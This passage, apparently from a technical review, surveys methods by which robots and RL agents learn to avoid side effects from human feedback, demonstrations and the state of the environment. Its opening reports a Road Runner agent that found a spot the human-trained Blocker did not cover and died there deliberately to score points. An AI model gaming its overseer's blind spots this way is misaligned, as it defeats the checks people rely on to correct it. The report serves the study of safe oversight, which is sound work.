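Road Runner was harder. The agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene, presumably because that position looked different from its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

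The researchers looked through the 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not reach zero. Without oversight, it was 0.005. Even occasional mistakes by the overseer can therefore matter a good deal, because a learning agent will find and exploit them.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

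$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Safer agents are therefore more expensive to supervise in this way, because the overseer spends nearly all the time watching nothing happen. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

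Approval through random queries avoids this problem because the agent can ask about dangerous actions without taking them. At 0.8 seconds each, 7,000 answers would take a little over an hour and a half. People would probably need longer per answer, since they would have to imagine each situation instead of seeing it in a game they were already watching.

Later systems still rely heavily on people. According to *UniIntervene++*, operators generally have to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system trains a second agent to decide when to step in, supply the correction and decide when to return control to the robot, with the human as a backup.

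### Side effects that depend on a sequence of actions

A passenger might not mind if a self-driving car splashes through one puddle but object if it keeps doing so throughout the trip. The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues cannot represent this preference unless the state includes a count of earlier splashes. It gives each action its own penalty and adds them up, so the tenth splash adds no penalty if the first one added none.

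In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) have people judge whole runs instead. Each run has one label: no side effect, mild or severe. The agent uses these runs to learn a *finite state controller*, a small machine with a few nodes that serve as its memory. After each action, the controller receives a short description, such as "fast, puddle, pedestrians nearby", and moves to another node. At the end of the run, it predicts the label.

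The agent then plans with a linear program similar to the switch robot's. Its occupancy measures $y(u,s,a)$ now count how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the controller is in node $u$. Two further constraints limit the loss in the task and the expected number of side effects:

$$V^* - \sum_{u,s,a} y(u,s,a)\,r(s,a) \le \zeta, \qquad y(c) \le \alpha_c \ \text{ for each category } c$$

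$V^*$ is the best task value, $\zeta$ is the slack, $y(c)$ is the expected discounted number of side effects in category $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is the number the user will tolerate.

In the box-pushing test, dirtying up to a quarter of the rug counted as mild and dirtying more counted as severe. The agent learned from 75 runs, and a controller with eight nodes classified about 91% of new runs correctly. In the driving test, going fast through puddles for more than a quarter of the route counted as mild and splashing pedestrians counted as severe. The agent learned from 300 runs, and a controller with seven nodes classified about 89% of new runs correctly.

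The researchers set the tolerance to zero and simulated 10,000 runs of each plan. In the driving test, the agent caused no side effects with a slack of 15%, 20% or 25%. In the box-pushing test, it caused none at 20% or 25% but found no plan at 15%. The agent did better than the controllers' accuracy might suggest because it only needed to find one good plan that the controller correctly classified as harmless.

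The lexicographic method failed in these tests, as expected, because it cannot represent their side effects. It also failed when each side effect followed immediately from one action. Even with perfect knowledge of the side effects, it caused them in about 97% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run.

Srivastava and colleagues trace the failure to the way the method divides the slack among states. In a small example, the agent can protect the rug by wrapping the box, which incurs a loss of 5, equal to the slack. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lexicographic rule allows a loss of only 0.05 in any one state, so it rules out wrapping. The linear program limits only the total loss, so the agent can use the whole slack on one action. The robot deciding whether to walk around the rug has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, a slack of 3 allows a loss of only 0.15 per state,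 but the robot incurs nearly all of the detour's loss in the state where it turns off the direct route.

The good results of 2022 are hard to reconcile with this. The two papers use different measures, the average penalty in the earlier one and the share of runs with any side effect in the later one. The discount factor was also lower in 2022, which allows a larger loss in each state. But slowing down for a puddle means a loss of 1, and under the strict rule the 2022 car could do so only with a total slack of about 20, far more than its trips would have needed. Its planner probably used a looser rule. Wray and colleagues say that the limit for each state is a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice.

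The designer has to supply the controller's short descriptions, and if these leave out pedestrians, the controller cannot learn that splashing them is worse. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, also learn from labels on whole runs. They train a model to recognise the harmful patterns, then combine it with the model of the environment so the agent can learn safe behaviour. They report that their approach scales well and works in continuous environments, which Srivastava and colleagues had left to future work.

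## Choosing which states to ask about and in what form

A person may be willing to guide a robot's arm around a glass bowl but not through every movement across an empty table. Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 method would ask for the same form of feedback in both places. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what form, an approach they call *adaptive feedback selection*.

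In each round, the robot picks a batch of states and one form of feedback for the whole batch, then asks the person about those states. It then retrains a random forest that predicts whether each action causes no side effect (penalty 0), a mild one (5) or a severe one (10). Besides approvals, corrections and demonstrations, the robot can ask for *annotated* approvals and corrections, in which the person also says how severe the harm is, or a *ranking*, in which the person picks the safer of two actions.

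### Asking where the predictions were wrong

Side effects usually depend on features such as the type of surface, so the robot clusters states with similar features. In the first round, it splits its questions equally among the clusters. After that, it asks more questions in clusters where the latest answers contradicted its predictions. The researchers call the states it selects *critical states*.

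For a cluster $k$, the robot calculates

$$IG(k) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s\in\Omega_k}\sum_{l}\hat p_t(l\mid s)\,\log\frac{\hat p_t(l\mid s)}{\hat q_{t-1}(l\mid s)}$$

$\Omega_k$ is the set of states in that cluster that the robot has just asked about, and $l$ runs over the three severity labels. $\hat p_t(l\mid s)$ is the share of actions in state $s$ labeled $l$ in the feedback so far, and $\hat q_{t-1}(l\mid s)$ is the share the model predicted before the latest answers. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If three clusters score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the next batch has 20 states, the robot takes 12, 6 and 2 states from them. It always takes at least one state from each cluster.

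In the paper's example, the model predicts that all four actions in a state are harmless, and the person then rejects one of them. Because the person only approves or rejects actions, without rating severity, the robot labels the rejected action as severe. The predicted shares of harmless, mild and severe actions are 1, 0 and 0, while the shares from the feedback are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. The divergence formula divides by zero here, so a working program has to replace the zeros with small numbers. With predicted shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.60.

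The formula compares only shares, so it can miss a serious mistake. Suppose the model predicts that only moving left causes severe harm, but the person says that only moving right does. The shares are the same, so the divergence is zero even though the model is wrong about both actions.

### Weighing usefulness against effort

To choose the form of feedback, the robot needs two figures for each form $f$: the chance $\psi(f)$ that the person will answer and the cost $C(f)$ of answering, in time or mental effort. It picks the form with the highest score:

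$$f^* = \arg\max_f\ \frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $t$ is the round number, $n_f$ is how many times the robot has received feedback in that form, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root is an exploration bonus that makes the robot more likely to try rarely used forms.

$V_f$ is the average divergence between the feedback and the model's predictions *after* the model has learned from that feedback. It is in the denominator, so a form of feedback scores higher when $V_f$ is smaller. However, the paper calls $V_f$ the information gain and describes the method as maximising it.

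The table shows how the formula works in round 10, with invented numbers.

| Form | Chance of an answer | Cost | Remaining mismatch | Times used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.25 + 0.68 = 1.93 |
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.25 + 0.88 = **3.13** |
| Ranking | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 + 1.52 = 2.52 |

The robot asks for approvals. Corrections leave less mismatch, but they take four times the effort and the person provides them only half the time. If approvals left a mismatch of 0.8, their score would drop to 2.00 and the robot would try a second ranking.

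A small mismatch shows only that the model can reproduce the answers it was given. If the robot asks for approvals in a region where it had already correctly predicted that everything is harmless, the mismatch is close to zero and approvals get a very high score, although the robot has learned almost nothing. At a mismatch of 0.01, the first term for approvals would be 90. Even after 100 rounds, the exploration bonus for a form used once is only about 2.1, so the robot would keep asking for approvals until the mismatch rose again. The formula can also favour a form that produces wrong labels, if they are consistent enough for the model to learn.

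After learning the penalties, the robot adds them to the task reward. The experiments gave both equal weight, so the robot would take a detour of up to about five moves to avoid one mild side effect. The method has no slack parameter for the user to set.

### Tests with simulated answers

The researchers first tested the method in four simulated domains. In *navigation*, a robot crosses a city, where driving over grass is a mild side effect and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one. In *vase*, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe. Side effects are unavoidable in both. In *push*, from the Safety Gymnasium test environments, pushing a box through a hazard zone does harm unless the robot wraps the box first, which takes one move. The fourth domain is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars and being hit is a severe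 side effect.

For Freeway, the feedback came from recordings of people's gameplay and gaze. The robot treated an action as acceptable if its outcome matched the direction of the player's gaze. This rule seems doubtful for side effects, since people also look at what they want to avoid.

The comparison methods included an agent that ignored side effects, one that was given all the penalties, and versions that always chose the form requiring the least effort from the person, always chose the form the person was most likely to answer, or picked states at random. Another method, from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), chooses the form of feedback according to how reliably the person gives each one. In every domain, adaptive feedback selection incurred penalties similar to or lower than those of the other learning methods.

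It paid for this with longer routes. The 2026 version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, which leaves out Freeway, gives these average task costs for a query budget of 400:

| Method | Navigation | Vase | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive feedback selection | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
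| Knows all penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

The paper concludes that the method reduces side effects without substantially affecting task performance. This is hard to reconcile with the navigation results, where the task cost rose by 79%. It rose by 42% even for the agent that knew all the penalties, so much of the increase was needed to avoid harm. The rest probably came from detours around places that the robot had wrongly learned to avoid.

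Critical states were also easy to find in these domains. Navigation has three combinations of the features used for learning: concrete, dry grass, and grass with a puddle. Vase also has three, and the paper lists four for push. With three clusters, the robot only chooses which of three kinds of cell to ask about. In a house with hundreds of kinds of object, the clusters would have to group unlike things together, and the method has not been shown to work there. The closest test was Freeway, where the clusters depended on the coordinates of ten cars.

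### Whether mixing forms helps, and in what order

The 2024 version also tested forms of feedback singly and in pairs. Corrections alone needed the least feedback, as they had in the earlier box-pushing and driving experiments. Approvals and rankings did much better when combined with corrections. Combining approvals with annotated approvals still took far more samples.

The best order varied. The robot learned faster in push when demonstrations came before corrections, but did better in vase when they came after. The researchers argue that people usually can't work out the right order in advance, which is their main reason for letting the robot choose as it goes. But all the pairs they single out as successful include corrections, which may account for much of the benefit. If so, the best argument for mixing is that it saves effort, since someone has to watch the robot throughout to correct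 it.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) provides better evidence that variety in the form of feedback itself helps. They train neural networks to score a person's demonstration or correction higher than slightly altered copies of it, and to score the robot's attempts in the order the person ranks them. Simulated users taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee close to a table or to keep it away from a laptop. Each version of the method received six pieces of feedback, and the one given two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings did better than those given six of any one form or three each of any two.

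Corrections were again important. Among the versions that used one or two forms of input, the best used corrections alone or corrections with demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its model after each correction but receiving all its demonstrations before the first update.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm. The combined method learned better than two of the three comparison methods on two tasks, and better than all three on the third. The comparison methods were different learning algorithms, though, so the study does not show how much of the advantage came from mixing types of feedback. Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier to teach, and how much they liked giving varied feedback did not differ significantly between methods.

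Mehta and Losey collected demonstrations first, then corrections, then rankings. They cite an earlier proof that a robot should collect feedback people volunteer before it asks questions. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fixed order like this can be a mistake when people are bad at demonstrating.

### How reliable each form is

Ghosal and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six forms this way. In a comparison, for example, the person chooses between two runs, and in a correction the person chooses among possible changes to one run. People are more likely to choose better options, and a number $\beta$ expresses how much more likely. For a comparison between runs $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$,

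$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)}+e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the person answers at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost always picks the better run.

Suppose $A$ is worth 1 and $B$ is worth 2, but the person picks $A$ by mistake. Under the true reward, this mistake has a probability of 0.27 if the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, but less than 0.01 if it assumes $\beta = 5$. With $\beta = 5$, the robot will therefore nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. Underestimating $\beta$ does less damage. If the person never errs, the true reward still fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever value of $\beta$ the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a low value when $\beta$ is uncertain.

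The robot can estimate $\beta$ by telling the person what to aim for and seeing how well their feedback fits that goal. In simulations, 20 pieces of feedback of each form were enough for the robot to do nearly as well as one that knew the true value. The best form of feedback also depended on $\beta$. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable but less informative when people made many mistakes, even if $\beta$ was the same for both forms.

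Adaptive feedback selection has no such parameter, because it assumes that answers are immediate and accurate. The simulated person in its experiments chose only among safe actions. The method also turns every answer into a label, which can introduce errors even when the person makes none. If the robot asks a person to rank two actions that both cause severe harm, it gives the chosen one a penalty of 0. Under the model of Ghosal and colleagues, the same answer would show only that the chosen action is probably no worse than the other.

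The method also uses information gain in the usual sense, meaning how much an answer is expected to change the robot's beliefs, so higher is better. It does not account for how much effort each form of query requires.

### A trial with people

The 2024 version left user studies to future work. For the 2026 version, Anand and colleagues had 30 people, aged 18 to 72, teach a robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting the objects around it. Participants first practised answering four questions in each of four forms: approval, correction, demonstration and ranking. They then rated how likely they were to answer questions in each form and how much effort answering took. These ratings set the robot's values for $\psi$ and $C$. Every participant taught the robot with all four methods in the table.

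| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive form, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Choosing both the states and the form clearly worked better than choosing only one. The advantage over the method of Ghosal and colleagues is much less certain, because the difference in penalty is 1.17 and the standard error for adaptive feedback selection is 1.21. The study also did not establish that the full method reduces workload, since the only significant difference in workload was between random states and the method of Ghosal and colleagues.

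Participants also rated how well the robot's choices matched their own views. On a seven-point scale, adaptive feedback selection averaged 3.79 for the forms it chose and 3.14 for the states. The researchers take these ratings as a sign that participants found the questions relevant, but both are below the midpoint of 4.

The values of $\psi$ and $C$ stay the same for the whole session and in every state, so the robot cannot represent someone who gladly makes corrections near a glass bowl but not elsewhere, even though the paper uses a similar case to motivate the method. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes a person's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions under which feedback is given. A fiftieth correction may well tire a person more than the first, but the formula assigns both the same cost.

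Some questions are also harder to answer than others of the same form. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) propose choosing each question by weighing the robot's uncertainty about the answer against the person's. A robot that did this would avoid asking people to rank two actions that seem equally safe to them.

In the arm study, the researchers decided in advance which collisions were mild and which were severe, and they showed participants examples of safe and harmful behaviour, so the study did not test whether the robot could learn what each participant personally minded. None of the four forms let participants report severity, so the robot had to treat every rejected action as severe.

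## Inferring what to leave alone from demonstrations and from the state of the environment

People often show what they want left alone without being asked. If somebody always walks around a lawn when crossing it would be quicker, she probably has a reason to keep off the grass. *Constraint inference* means working out from such behaviour what a person was avoiding. The demonstration method of Saisubramanian and colleagues marks the robot's action as harmful wherever the person did something else. Constraint inference also uses how much the person gave up, so a long detour is stronger evidence of a constraint than a choice between two equally short routes.

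### How a detour counts as evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a robot that knows the layout and the task reward but not the prohibitions. It assumes that people usually choose routes with a high reward and occasionally choose worse ones. Under a set of prohibitions $C$, the probability of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

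$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the route $\xi$. If any demonstration violates $C$, the probability is zero.

Suppose it takes 4 steps to cross the lawn and 6 to walk around it, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If people may cross, the detour has a probability of $e^{-6}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6}) \approx 0.12$. If they may not, the detour is the only route and has a probability of 1. One demonstration of the detour therefore multiplies the odds of a prohibition by about 8.4, two by 70 and three by 590. Scobee and Sastry start by treating all prohibitions as equally likely. A robot that initially gave this prohibition a 1% probability would raise it to about 86% after three demonstrations.

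These figures depend heavily on the assumed reward. If the penalty per step were only 0.5, because the person was in less of a hurry, one detour would favour the prohibition by 3.7 to 1, compared with about 56 to 1 if the penalty were 2. The person may also have wanted the longer walk, perhaps for her dog's sake, in which case the robot would infer a prohibition that does not exist.

A single crossing, however, rules out the prohibition completely, even if the person crossed by mistake and had kept off the grass a hundred times before. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness and suggest that later work should allow for occasional violations.

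### Adding one prohibition at a time

A prohibition makes the demonstrations more probable by removing other routes from $Z(C)$. The best prohibition to add removes the routes people would otherwise have been most likely to take, but none that they did take.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with no prohibitions. For each state, action and feature, it calculates the share of predicted routes that would include it. Among those that appear in no demonstration, it forbids the one with the largest share, then recalculates the shares and repeats. It stops when another prohibition would barely reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted routes. This greedy method may miss the best combination, but its first two prohibitions remove at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and larger sets remove at least 63% as much as the best set of the same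 size.

In a test on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found prohibitions on states, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The agents were heading for the bottom right corner and would hardly ever have made that move anyway, so its absence was little evidence of a ban. The omission does no harm when the destination is the same, but a robot heading somewhere else might make the forbidden move.

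The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered as forbidden and wrongly marked three others.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose the garden also has a gravel path that takes 6 steps, the same as the paved path around the lawn. Somebody takes the paved path once. The table gives the probability of that choice under different prohibitions.

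| Forbidden | Probability of the paved path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Gravel path | 0.12 |
| Lawn | 0.50 |
| Lawn and gravel path | 1.00 |

The highest-scoring explanation also forbids the gravel path, although she may have had no objection to it. The same happens in any environment, because forbidding something nobody did can only lower $Z(C)$. The highest-scoring explanation therefore forbids everything the demonstrators did not do.

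Scobee and Sastry rely on their stopping rule to prevent this. In the example, however, forbidding the gravel path reduces the divergence by 0.69. This is well above the threshold of 0.1 used in their tests, so the algorithm would forbid the path. In their grid experiments too, with fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the prohibitions could fit the behaviour closely even though many of them were false.

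Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for each prohibition, as in a version of the objective in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The lawn accounts for 79% of the expected routes and the gravel path for 11%, so any penalty between 0.11 and 0.79 would forbid only the lawn. But the designer has to choose the penalty without knowing which prohibitions are real, and a high penalty would miss prohibitions on things people rarely want to do.

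### Learning from several tasks

If the person prefers the paved path, more walks to the same place might never settle the question, but a different errand could. For example, if she has to fetch a parcel from the far end of the gravel path, she will walk on the gravel and still keep off the grass.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for a constraint that holds across several tasks, such as that drivers must avoid the scene of an accident wherever they are going. They generate routes that would have done better on each task's objective than the demonstrated ones, assume that each of these routes breaks the constraint somewhere, and search for an unsafe region that explains the demonstrations from all the tasks.

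Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, so the demonstrations of both tasks should satisfy the same constraint. The method represents this constraint as a function $c$ that gives a cost to each state and action, and it alternates between two steps. First, it trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint. Then it looks for a new $c$ that assigns higher costs to the trained policies than to the experts:

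$$\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, J(\pi^i,c) - J(\pi_E^i,c) \,\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $\pi^i$ is the trained policy for task $i$, $\pi_E^i$ is the expert's policy, and $J(\pi,c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy. The full version adds a term that keeps $c$ from changing too abruptly. The search also excludes any constraint that gives an expert a positive total cost, so the errand over the gravel rules out a ban on the gravel path.

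In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to 10 different goals. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a penalty. The method had demonstrations of every task but no map. It learned false walls from a single task, and these would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training 10 constraints separately and combining them also failed. When the researchers trained one constraint on all 10 tasks, it roughly reproduced the maze, and the robot matched the experts in reward and safety.

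Guaranteeing such a result is much harder. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which would be 400 for a 10 by 10 grid with four actions. They argue that this is unnecessary if future tasks resemble the observed ones, because the robot then needs to know the constraint only where those tasks lead. Even so, by the inequality in their proof, estimating 1,000 candidate constraints to within 1 unit of cost with 95% confidence requires about 2,100 tasks of 10 steps each. This is a worst-case figure, and the method did well with 10 tasks in the experiment.

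The experts in the tests were policies trained with the true constraint. A household would have to supply human demonstrations and a reward function for each task.

### Demonstrators whose goals are unknown

An observer often cannot tell what someone is trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who take different routes in different styles but all keep a proper distance. Its method, CoCoRL, assumes only that each driver is safe.

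CoCoRL describes each driver's policy by how much of each feature it accumulates on average. Suppose the features are time spent driving fast and time spent close to the car in front. One driver averages 8 and 2, and another averages 2 and 6. A policy that follows each driver half the time averages 5 and 4. If the safety rules are limits on weighted sums of these features, any mixture of two safe policies is also safe. CoCoRL therefore allows every mixture of the demonstrated policies and forbids all other policies.

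Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is certain to be safe. A driver who averaged 2 on each feature would seem more careful than either demonstrator but would still fall outside the permitted set, because the method does not assume that less of a feature is better.

They also show why learning an ordinary reward function from the demonstrations can fail. Suppose people are allowed to cross the lawn on at most half of their trips. The best policy is to cross on exactly half. But any reward that makes this mixture optimal makes crossing every time equally good, so a robot that follows the learned reward might always cross.

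Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only recombine what the demonstrators did, so it may do very badly on a new task. If no demonstrator walked to the shed, mixing their walks may not produce a route there. Lindner and colleagues answer part of this objection by proving that the loss disappears as the number of demonstrations grows, if the demonstrators are close to optimal and their goals vary enough. But the number of demonstrations needed depends on how many corners the safe region has, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. They report that in gridworlds and a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned safe behaviour and could apply the constraints to different tasks, while methods that learned only a reward were often unsafe.

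CoCoRL doesn't require people to specify each demonstrator's goal, but it needs demonstrations that cover what the robot will later do. Kim and colleagues' method lets the robot depart further from the demonstrated behaviour because it uses information about what the experts would have gained by breaking the rules.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers try to learn more from each demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the garden, a robot could ask someone to walk between two points where the shortest route is the gravel path. Her route would show whether gravel is permitted, without her having to think about which surfaces are.

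Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the constraints that several experts share from their individual preferences. If a robot assumed that everyone in the garden was in a hurry, it would wrongly infer from the dog walker's long route that shorter routes were forbidden. It could avoid this mistake by modelling her preference for long walks separately, provided other people's behaviour helped distinguish that preference from a constraint.

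Other researchers use inferred constraints directly in control. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint* (2025) adopts Kim and colleagues' multi-task approach to learn control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a moving system inside a safe region. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train a policy to follow the constraints that experts demonstrate, and report that it can handle several types of constraint at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies a learned collision constraint to a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

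All these methods still need somebody to perform a task while the robot watches or records.

### What an intact vase implies

A robot that enters a lived-in room can see the results of what people did there, even though it didn't watch them do it. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most people would take care not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it.

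*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* turns this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she probably took care to avoid it.

The algorithm represents Alice's preferences by a list of weights $\theta$, one for each feature, such as the number of broken vases. It looks for the weights that best explain the present state $s_0$. Since it did not see how the room came to be this way, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

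$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It assumes, as Scobee and Sastry do, that Alice usually but not always acts in line with her preferences. A prior discourages extreme weights.

The evidence that Alice minds breaking the vase builds up as it survives more trips. Suppose that on half of her trips the direct route goes over the vase and takes 4 steps, while the way around takes 6. If she doesn't mind breaking the vase, it survives a trip with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.56$. If she does mind, suppose that it always survives. An intact vase is then only 1.8 times as likely if she minds as if she doesn't after one trip, but about 18 times as likely after five.

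### Tests in small gridworlds

The paper compares RLSP with a robot that considers only its assigned task, one that is penalized for any difference from the initial state, and one that uses Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability. In the toy train test, a train moves around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. In the apple test, the robot receives no task and has to infer from a partly filled basket that Alice wants more apples. In the battery tests, the train stops unless somebody supplies a new battery, and the assigned task mentions keeping the train running only in the easy version.

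| Test | Task only | Any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
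| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoids all change immediately breaks the toy train to stop it from moving. In the battery tests, both general penalties discourage the robot from using up a battery. RLSP infers that Alice approves of using a battery to keep the train running, because one battery is already gone and the train is still running.

The algorithm made some right decisions for partly wrong reasons. It inferred both that Alice wanted the train running and that she disliked batteries, since either would explain why a battery was gone. In the vase room, it gave carpets a small positive value because the likely routes happened to cross them.

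The failure with the distant vase, described in the discussion of whitelists, occurs when the robot knows where Alice started. If the robot instead treats every starting point as equally likely, it also considers journeys that would have taken her past the vase, and so avoids breaking it. But this assumption weakens the evidence about the vase in the first test, because many of the added journeys would never have taken her near it.

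RLSP needs no human input beyond the existing state of the room. The designer still has to define the features and decide how much weight to give the inferred preferences relative to the assigned task. The researchers tuned this balance for every method in the comparison, which a robot's new owner could not easily do.

### How long people have been there and what they could change

The algorithm has to assume how many steps Alice took before the robot arrived. If the assumed number is too small, almost any preferences could explain the state of the room, so the robot learns little. In the tests, the robot then behaved roughly as if it had only the assigned task.

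If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been acting, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer looks like stronger evidence of care. But it becomes worse at inferring what she wants done. Two apples in the basket suggest that she is keen to collect them if she has had only a few steps, but that she hardly cares if she has had 100. For side effects, overestimating the time therefore seems better than underestimating it, although a large overestimate might lead the robot to protect things that had survived by luck.

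The robot also needs to know how the environment works. If it didn't know that the train moves by itself, it might think Alice had put the train where it is. If it wrongly believed that people could not break vases by walking into them, an intact vase would not be evidence that people care about vases. The algorithm would also fail to infer that people value things they did nothing to bring about. The paper's example is the oxygen in the atmosphere.

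Inferred preferences can also conflict with the task. The algorithm chooses preferences that explain the observed state, so that state usually scores highly under them, and they tend to favour leaving everything as it is. In the apple test, they instead gave the robot a task. The researchers doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one Alice had assigned.

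### Simulating the past with learned models

RLSP can calculate the probability of every possible past only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP for larger ones. Deep RLSP works backwards from the observed state, using one neural network to predict the person's last action and another to predict the state before that action. It then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using a policy based on its current estimate of the person's preferences.

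The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the two simulations match. For example, if the vase is intact but the current weights imply that the person wants it broken, the backward simulation contains an intact vase while the forward one ends with the vase broken. The algorithm therefore raises the value of intact vases and lowers that of broken ones. It also learns the features by training a network to compress and reconstruct states, so the designer does not have to list them.

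The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots. They trained policies for four tasks, took a few states from each, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the behaviour. The table gives the average scores from 10 states. The averaging method ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying close to the observed states. GAIL, an established imitation method, received the actions as well as the states.

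| Task | Original policy | Deep RLSP | Averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

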